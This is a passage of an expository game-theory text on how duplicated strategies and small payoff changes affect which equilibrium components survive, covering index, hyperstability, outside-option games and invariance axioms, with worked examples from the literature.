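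Suppose a player must use own vertices a and b with probability 0.5 each, and copied vertices c and d with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. If t is the probability of the pair (a, c), the other probabilities follow:

| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| a | t | 0.5 − t |
| b | 0.6 − t | t − 0.1 |

Every t from 0.1 to 0.5 gives the required totals. The convex penalty is the same for all these mixtures, because it too depends only on the totals. The equilibria equivalent to the chosen profile therefore form at least a segment, much like the square in duplicated Matching Pennies.

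The theorem promises a single equilibrium for each chosen profile, so the proof needs a final perturbation that leaves one representative.

Govindan and colleagues choose an extreme point of the set of equivalent mixtures and penalise the pairs it does not use. In the example, t = 0.5 does not use the pair (a, d), so choosing it means penalising that pair. Any other mixture gives (a, d) positive probability, and the player can avoid the penalty by raising t to 0.5 without changing the totals. The penalty applies only when the other players use strategies associated with the same chosen profile, so it does not interfere near the other chosen profiles.

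This is like subtracting ε from H₂ to select a corner of the square. The bonuses εvᵢvⱼ can also select interior points, but the proof works with any representative because all of them are equivalent to the chosen profile.

An extreme point might use too few pairs to have the chosen index. If c and d also had probability 0.5 each, one extreme point would mix (a, c) and (b, d) evenly, and the other would mix (a, d) and (b, c) evenly. With only two pairs in use, the player could not vary their own strategy and the copy independently. The proof avoids this by moving the vertices of the triangulation slightly. In the example with 0.6 and 0.4, each extreme point uses three pairs, which is enough for both to vary independently.

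We now show that the selected profile is the only equilibrium in its set. All the other strategies are inferior replies, so we can delete them without changing the profile's index. In the smaller game, each player's payoff is a sum of terms that each involve only one other player. The indifference conditions are therefore linear, and the equilibria that use all the remaining strategies form a convex set. A convex set with an isolated point contains only that point, so there is only one such equilibrium.

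The proof for components of index 0 has no corresponding step, because it leaves no equilibria near the component to choose between.

### How many duplicates the proof adds

Two duplicates were enough to select any interior point of the square in Matching Pennies, but the general proof can add an enormous number of duplicates. With the eleven strategies in the earlier example, a player's mixed strategies form a ten-dimensional simplex. The proof triangulates this simplex again by repeated barycentric subdivisions, each of which adds a vertex in the interior of every edge, triangle and higher-dimensional face.

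Subdividing a ten-dimensional simplex once gives 2¹¹ − 1 = 2,047 vertices. If both players' strategy sets have this many vertices, pairing each player's own vertices with copies of the other player's gives each player 2,047², or about 4.2 million, pure strategies. Further subdivisions increase this number.

Like the proof about sustainable equilibria, this one gives no upper limit on the size of the construction, because the required fineness depends on how quickly f and the bonuses vary. The examples show that much smaller constructions are sometimes possible, but finding them requires using the particular game's structure.

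## Games with an outside option: why adding duplicates changes what survives

Duplicated strategies created the continuum of equilibria in Matching Pennies. The entry game had a continuum without duplicates, because the incumbent's plan is never carried out if the entrant stays out. The same happens in outside-option games. In these games, player 1 either leaves, which ends the game with fixed payoffs, or enters, and then both players choose simultaneously.

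Pahl and Pimienta open with an example in which entry leads to a version of Battle of the Sexes.

| | ℓ | r |
|---|---|---|
| L | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| R | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |
| Out | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

Suppose player 2 plans to play ℓ with probability q. Player 1 earns 3q from L, 1 − q from R and 2 from leaving, so leaving is a best reply whenever q is at most 2/3. If player 1 leaves, player 2 gets 2 from any plan. The profiles in which player 1 leaves and q is between 0 and 2/3 therefore form a segment of equilibria.

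Player 1 never plays R in equilibrium, because R earns at most 1. So if player 1 enters at all, it plays L. Player 2 then plays ℓ, and player 1 enters for sure. The only equilibrium outside the segment is therefore (L, ℓ), which is strict.

### Finitely many outcomes

The result that most games have finitely many equilibria does not apply here, because a table that comes from this game tree always has two equal cells in its bottom row. The tree has five endpoints and so ten payoffs, while an arbitrary table of this size has twelve. Small changes to the ten payoffs only move the end of the segment. For example, if player 1 gets 2.1 instead of 2 for leaving, the segment extends to q = 0.7.

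For generic payoffs in a game tree, the set of equilibrium outcomes is finite even if the set of equilibria is infinite. An outcome is a probability distribution over the endpoints of the tree. The result requires perfect recall, meaning players never forget what they knew or did. Govindan and Wilson credit the result to Kreps and Wilson's 1982 work and to a 2001 paper of their own.

All equilibria in a component therefore have the same outcome, because the outcome changes continuously with the profile and a continuous function with finitely many values is constant on a connected set. In the example, the segment has the outcome "player 1 leaves", and the strict equilibrium has the outcome (L, ℓ). The choice of component thus determines the outcome, while the choice of a point within it affects only unused plans.

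Exceptional payoffs can produce a continuum of equilibrium outcomes. If player 1's payoff from Out were exactly 3, player 1 could mix L and Out in any proportion while player 2 played ℓ.

### Removing the equilibria in which player 1 leaves

The strict equilibrium has index +1, so the segment has index 0. As in the entry game, a small bonus removes the segment. Player 1 never plays R because leaving strictly dominates it. If player 2 gets an extra ε for ℓ when player 1 leaves, ℓ is strictly better than r against both L and Out, so (L, ℓ) is the only equilibrium that remains.

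This change needs no duplicate, but it is possible only in the table, because in the tree player 2 receives the same payoff at the endpoint "Out" whatever they planned to do. Still, a natural interpretation of the bonus is that player 1 intends to leave but, with probability ε, enters and plays L by mistake, so player 2 earns ε more from ℓ than from r.

Adding a duplicate to the game tree can rule out leaving, even if no payoffs change, when we also require backward induction, meaning that players would still play an equilibrium after an unexpected move. Leaving satisfies this requirement in the original tree because (R, r) is an equilibrium after entry and would give player 1 a payoff of only 1.

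Now suppose we add a strategy X that duplicates the mixture "leave with probability 0.9, enter and play L with probability 0.1". In the new tree, player 1 first decides whether to leave immediately, and otherwise chooses L, R or X. Player 2 moves only if player 1 enters, and does not see which choice led to entry. X earns at least 1.8 and R at most 1, so if player 1 does not leave immediately, she never chooses R. If player 2 gets to move, player 1 must be playing L, either directly or through X. Player 2 therefore plays ℓ, and player 1 prefers L to leaving.

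In *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection in Generic Extensive-Form Games*, Govindan and Wilson (2025) rule out an equilibrium outcome of a signalling game by using a similar strategy that is slightly worse than the mixture it approximates.

Forward induction, an informal argument, leads to the same conclusion. A player 1 who enters has given up a payoff of 2, and only (L, ℓ) gives more, so player 2 should expect L. Van Damme proposed in 1989 that a solution should follow this reasoning whenever exactly one equilibrium after entry gives player 1 more than leaving does. *On Forward Induction and Evolutionary and Strategic Stability* (Hauk and Hurkens, 1999; published in 2002) shows that robustness to payoff changes does not always lead to the same choice as forward induction.

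### A component of index 0 that survives every small payoff change

Their first example gives each player three strategies after entry.

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 5, 4 | −15, 0 | −11, 2 |
| M | −23, 0 | −1, 8 | 3, 1 |
| B | −1, 2 | −21, −2 | 1, 3 |
| Out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The game after entry has five equilibria, and only (T, L) gives player 1 more than 0. This equilibrium is strict and has index +1, so the component in which player 1 stays out has index 0. Player 2's mixed strategies form a triangle, and those that keep player 1 out form a hexagon inside it. Player 1 would enter and play T if player 2 were too likely to play L, and would enter and play M or B if player 2 were too likely to play R.

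Small changes to most of the payoffs only shift the edges of this hexagon. The changes that matter are those to player 2's payoffs when player 1 leaves. Let λ and ρ be the extra amounts that player 2 then gets for L and R, compared with C. For any small λ and ρ, positive or negative, there is an equilibrium near the component:

- If neither λ nor ρ is positive, player 1 leaves and player 2 plays C.
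- If ρ is at least 0 and 7λ is at most 8ρ, player 2 plays C with probability 3/4 and R with probability 1/4, and player 1 leaves except for an occasional M.
- In all other cases, player 2 mixes L and R evenly, and player 1 leaves except for an occasional B.

For example, let λ = 0.01 and ρ = 0. If player 2 responded to the bonus by always playing L, player 1 would enter with T. Suppose instead that player 1 plays B with probability 1/101 and otherwise leaves. Player 2 then earns 3/101 from either L or R and less from C, so an even mixture of L and R is a best reply. Against that mixture, player 1 earns 0 from B, the same as from leaving, but −3 from T and −10 from M.

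Player 1's rare use of B thus cancels the bonus for L. In Pahl and Pimienta's game, only R could cancel the bonus for ℓ this way, but player 1 never plays R because leaving strictly dominates it.

The index is 0 because the equilibria near the component come in pairs whose indices cancel. With λ = 0.01 and ρ = 0, there is a second equilibrium near the component, in which player 1 plays M and B each with small probability, and player 2 plays L, C and R with probabilities 31/282, 10/282 and 241/282.

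Hauk and Hurkens describe this cancellation geometrically. Each corner of the hexagon gives an equilibrium for a wedge of directions in the plane of bonuses (λ, ρ). As we go once around the hexagon, the wedges sweep through more than a full turn clockwise and then return by the same amount anticlockwise, so the net number of turns is zero even though the wedges cover every direction.

### One duplicate removes the component

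Hauk and Hurkens then add a pure strategy z for player 2, which duplicates the mixture of L with probability 61/81 and C with probability 20/81. They give player 2 a bonus ε for playing z when player 1 leaves. The new column is below, with payoffs rounded to two decimals.

| | z |
|---|---|
| T | 0.06, 3.01 |
| M | −17.57, 1.98 |
| B | −5.94, 1.01 |
| Out | 0, ε |

For every positive ε, the only equilibrium is now (T, L). Suppose first that player 2 does not use R. Then M and B earn player 1 a negative payoff, so player 1 uses only T and Out. Player 2 does better with z than with C against both, so player 2 uses only L and z. T earns player 1 a positive payoff against both L and z, so player 1 plays T and player 2 plays L.

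Now suppose that player 2 does use R. Player 1 must sometimes leave, because every equilibrium after entry other than (T, L) gives player 1 a negative payoff. Player 1's equilibrium payoff is therefore 0.

If player 1 also used T, T would have to earn 0. At the strategies in the hexagon where T earns 0, M and B earn less, so player 1 would use only T and Out. But z is better than R against both T and Out, so player 2 would not use R.

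Player 1 therefore uses only M, B and Out. Against each of these, an even mixture of z and R is better than L, so player 2 does not use L. If player 1 used M but not B, C would be better than R, so player 2 would not use R. If player 1 used B but not M, R would be better than C, so player 2 would use only R and z. But as player 2 shifts weight from z to R, M becomes as good as Out before B does, so player 1 would not use B. If player 1 used only Out, z would be player 2's only best reply.

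The only remaining possibility is that player 1 uses both M and B. Both must then earn 0, which happens only when player 2 plays L, C and R with the probabilities 31/282, 10/282 and 241/282 given above. Since player 2 no longer uses L directly, all of the probability on L must come from z. But z contains 20 parts of C for every 61 parts of L, which is slightly more C than the required 10 parts for every 31, so this case is impossible.

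For this proof, the ratio of C to L in z's mixture must be greater than 10/31 (about 0.323) but less than 1/3, because otherwise T would not earn a positive payoff against z. The actual ratio is about 0.328.

### Hyperstability and the order of the quantifiers

The segment in Pahl and Pimienta's game fails to be payoff-robust even without duplicates. The component in Hauk and Hurkens's game is payoff-robust but not hyperstable. To say when duplicates can remove a component in general, we need to specify whether the allowed size of the payoff change may depend on the duplicates:

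- A component is hyperstable if, for every neighbourhood U of it and every equivalent game G′, there is a δ > 0 such that every payoff change of at most δ in G′ leaves an equilibrium equivalent to a profile in U.
- It is uniformly hyperstable if, for every neighbourhood U, there is a single δ > 0 with this property for all equivalent games.

In 2005, Govindan and Wilson published a theorem stating that a component is uniformly hyperstable if and only if its index is nonzero. In their 2004 draft, they called this condition just "hyperstability".

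The argument for one direction shows why the same δ works for every equivalent game. Take a neighbourhood of a component with no other equilibrium inside it or on its border. At every profile on the border, some player could gain at least g by changing strategy, where g is positive and the same for the whole border. Duplicates create no new payoffs, so g is also the same in every equivalent game. Changing payoffs by less than g/2 cannot eliminate a gain of g, so no equilibrium can cross the border. If the component's index is nonzero, an equilibrium therefore remains inside.

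If the index is 0, the theorem gives, for every δ, an equivalent game in which a payoff change of at most δ removes the component. The equivalent game may depend on δ, because smaller bonuses in the proof require a finer grid of duplicates. A component of index 0 might therefore survive small enough payoff changes in every equivalent game, even though the changes it can survive get ever smaller as duplicates are added. It would then be hyperstable but not uniformly hyperstable. This does not happen in Hauk and Hurkens's game, because the same duplicate z is enough to remove the component for every positive ε.

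Pahl and Pimienta prove that in any two-player game tree with generic payoffs, a component is hyperstable if and only if its index is nonzero, so the two definitions agree. According to Govindan and Wilson, a second paper by Pahl and Pimienta extends this result to any number of players. They conjecture that the definitions disagree for some finite games.

Von Schemde had already proved in 2004 that they agree for the component in which player 1 leaves in a two-player outside-option game. He does this by duplicating the outside option, Out. Player 2's bonuses when player 1 leaves are fixed if there is one copy of Out, but with several copies they can depend on which copy player 1 uses, so they can change with player 1's behaviour. Duplicating Out is essential in one of his examples, where the component has index 0 but is payoff-robust in every equivalent game that does not duplicate Out.

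### When leaving is hyperstable

Duplicates cannot remove every component that conflicts with forward induction. Hauk and Hurkens give a second example, in which leaving pays player 1 3.

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 6, 6 | 2, 2 | 0, 7 |
| M | 2, 2 | 6, 6 | 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 0 | 7, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Out | 3, 0 | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |

In one equilibrium after entry, player 1 mixes T and M evenly, player 2 mixes L and C evenly, and each gets 4. The other two equilibria after entry give player 1 only 8/3 and 1, so forward induction favours this one. Its index is −1 by Shapley's formula, since both players use two strategies and both payoff determinants are 32. The component in which player 1 leaves must therefore have index +2, which makes it hyperstable. The equilibrium favoured by forward induction is also hyperstable, so hyperstability does not distinguish between them.

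Forward induction is less convincing when the preferred equilibrium is mixed, because player 2 then has several best replies, and some may give player 1 a lower payoff than leaving would. Hauk and Hurkens therefore propose limiting the argument to games in which every best reply gives player 1 a higher payoff than leaving. Their example meets this condition, because if player 1 mixes T and M evenly, any mixture of L and C is a best reply for player 2, and all of them give player 1 a payoff of 4.

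If the preferred equilibrium is strict, the component in which player 1 leaves has index 0. Hauk and Hurkens left open whether that component could ever be hyperstable, and von Schemde's theorem implies that it cannot.

### Should a solution ignore duplicates?

Kohlberg and Mertens argued that a game's solution should stay the same when a mixed strategy is also listed as a pure one, because a player who can randomise gains nothing from the addition. Govindan and Wilson describe this requirement, called invariance, as a rule against presentation effects, in which the chosen equilibrium depends on how someone wrote down the game.

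Brandl and Brandt (2023), in *A Robust Characterization of Nash Equilibrium*, use a narrower form of invariance as one of three axioms. It covers only duplicates of pure strategies, which they call clones. Their axioms apply to any rule that selects at least one profile in every game:

- A player can divide probability among clones in any way, and deleting a clone changes nothing else.
- If the rule selects the same profile in two games, it also selects that profile in every weighted average of the two games.
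- A pure strategy that is strictly better than all of a player's other pure strategies, whatever the others do, has positive probability.

The only rule that satisfies all three axioms selects every Nash equilibrium of every game. Every refinement of Nash equilibrium therefore violates at least one of them. Nash equilibria always satisfy the third axiom, so a refinement that satisfies the first, which concerns clones, must violate the second.

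Selecting all equilibria in components of nonzero index is such a refinement. Consider a two-player game with strategies A and B for each player, where the payoffs are (3, −1) at (A, A) and 0 everywhere else. In equilibrium, player 2 always plays B and player 1 may play anything, so the equilibria form a single segment, which has index +1 and contains (B, B). Changing the payoffs at (A, A) to (−1, 3) swaps the players' roles, and (B, B) again belongs to the only component. The average of these two games has payoffs (1, 1) at (A, A) and 0 everywhere else. In that game, (B, B) is an isolated equilibrium of index 0, so it is not selected.

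The first axiom also forbids a solution from selecting just one of several equivalent profiles. A payoff change that leaves only one of these profiles does not violate the axiom, because the strategies are no longer clones after the change.

This raises an objection to hyperstability. If a duplicate is the same strategy under another name, it seems inconsistent to give a bonus to one copy and not the other. The result in Hauk and Hurkens's game depends on such a bonus. If the payoffs from z had to remain the weighted average of those from L and C, the changed game would be equivalent to a slightly changed version of the original, and the component would survive.

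One reply is that a payoff change tests the description of the game, in which each entry might be slightly wrong. Govindan and Wilson consider it unrealistic for a prediction to depend on infinitely precise payoffs. For example, a machine that randomises between L and C might be slightly more convenient than tossing a coin.

This reply is less convincing for the bonus on z, which player 2 receives only when player 1 leaves and player 2 has nothing to do. The bonus for ℓ in Pahl and Pimienta's game could represent a mistake by player 1, but no such mistake could make z better than both L and C, because z always earns a weighted average of the two. Duplicates also have less effect under stability concepts based on mistakes. If player 2 plays z by mistake, player 1 faces the same situation as if player 2 had played L or C by mistake in the proportions that z mixes them.

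### Which added strategies are irrelevant?

Govindan and Wilson use axioms to examine the choice between these kinds of robustness. They call the selection of components with nonzero index "essentiality" and compare it with Mertens's redefinition of stability, which requires robustness only to mistakes. Adding duplicate strategies affects neither, but they differ on which other added strategies should leave a solution unchanged.

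In a simple example from Kohlberg and Mertens, player 1 has only one strategy, Top, and player 2 gets 2 from either Left or Right. A larger game adds a strategy, Bottom, that is strictly worse for player 1.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Bottom | 1, a | 1, b |

Player 1 never plays Bottom in equilibrium, so the equilibria are the same for any a and b. But even a slight chance of Bottom gives player 2 a reason to choose Left if a is greater than b, or Right if a is less than b.

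One of Govindan and Wilson's axioms requires the solutions to stay the same whenever the added strategies are weakly dominated and leave the set of equilibria unchanged, regardless of the values of a and b. A weaker version applies only if the added strategies also don't change how the other players rank their own strategies. In the example, this means a = b. Bottom then looks like a duplicate of Top to player 2, although it is worse for player 1.

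Two similar axioms cover added players whose choices are irrelevant to the original players. Another axiom requires every solution to contain a quasi-perfect equilibrium, a form of backward induction that allows for small mistakes. For generic game trees, this axiom and the two stronger invariance axioms imply that every solution, once duplicates are removed, is a component of nonzero index. With the weaker invariance axioms instead, every solution contains a stable set in Mertens's sense.

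Govindan and Wilson prefer stability to essentiality because essentiality allows some equilibria that use weakly dominated strategies. Also, under its stronger axioms, two games can count as equivalent even when a player would respond differently to an unexpected move in each. They regard these as drawbacks of allowing a wide range of payoff changes.

Stability also has drawbacks. Hauk and Hurkens show that leaving is stable in Mertens's sense but not hyperstable in one of van Damme's outside-option games, so hyperstability, which considers a wider range of payoff changes, agrees better with forward induction there. Stability is also much harder to check. Govindan and Wilson call the task "forbidding" because it requires constructing the graph of equilibria over all the perturbed games and studying its topology. By contrast, the index of a component in an outside-option game often follows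 from the indices of the other equilibria.
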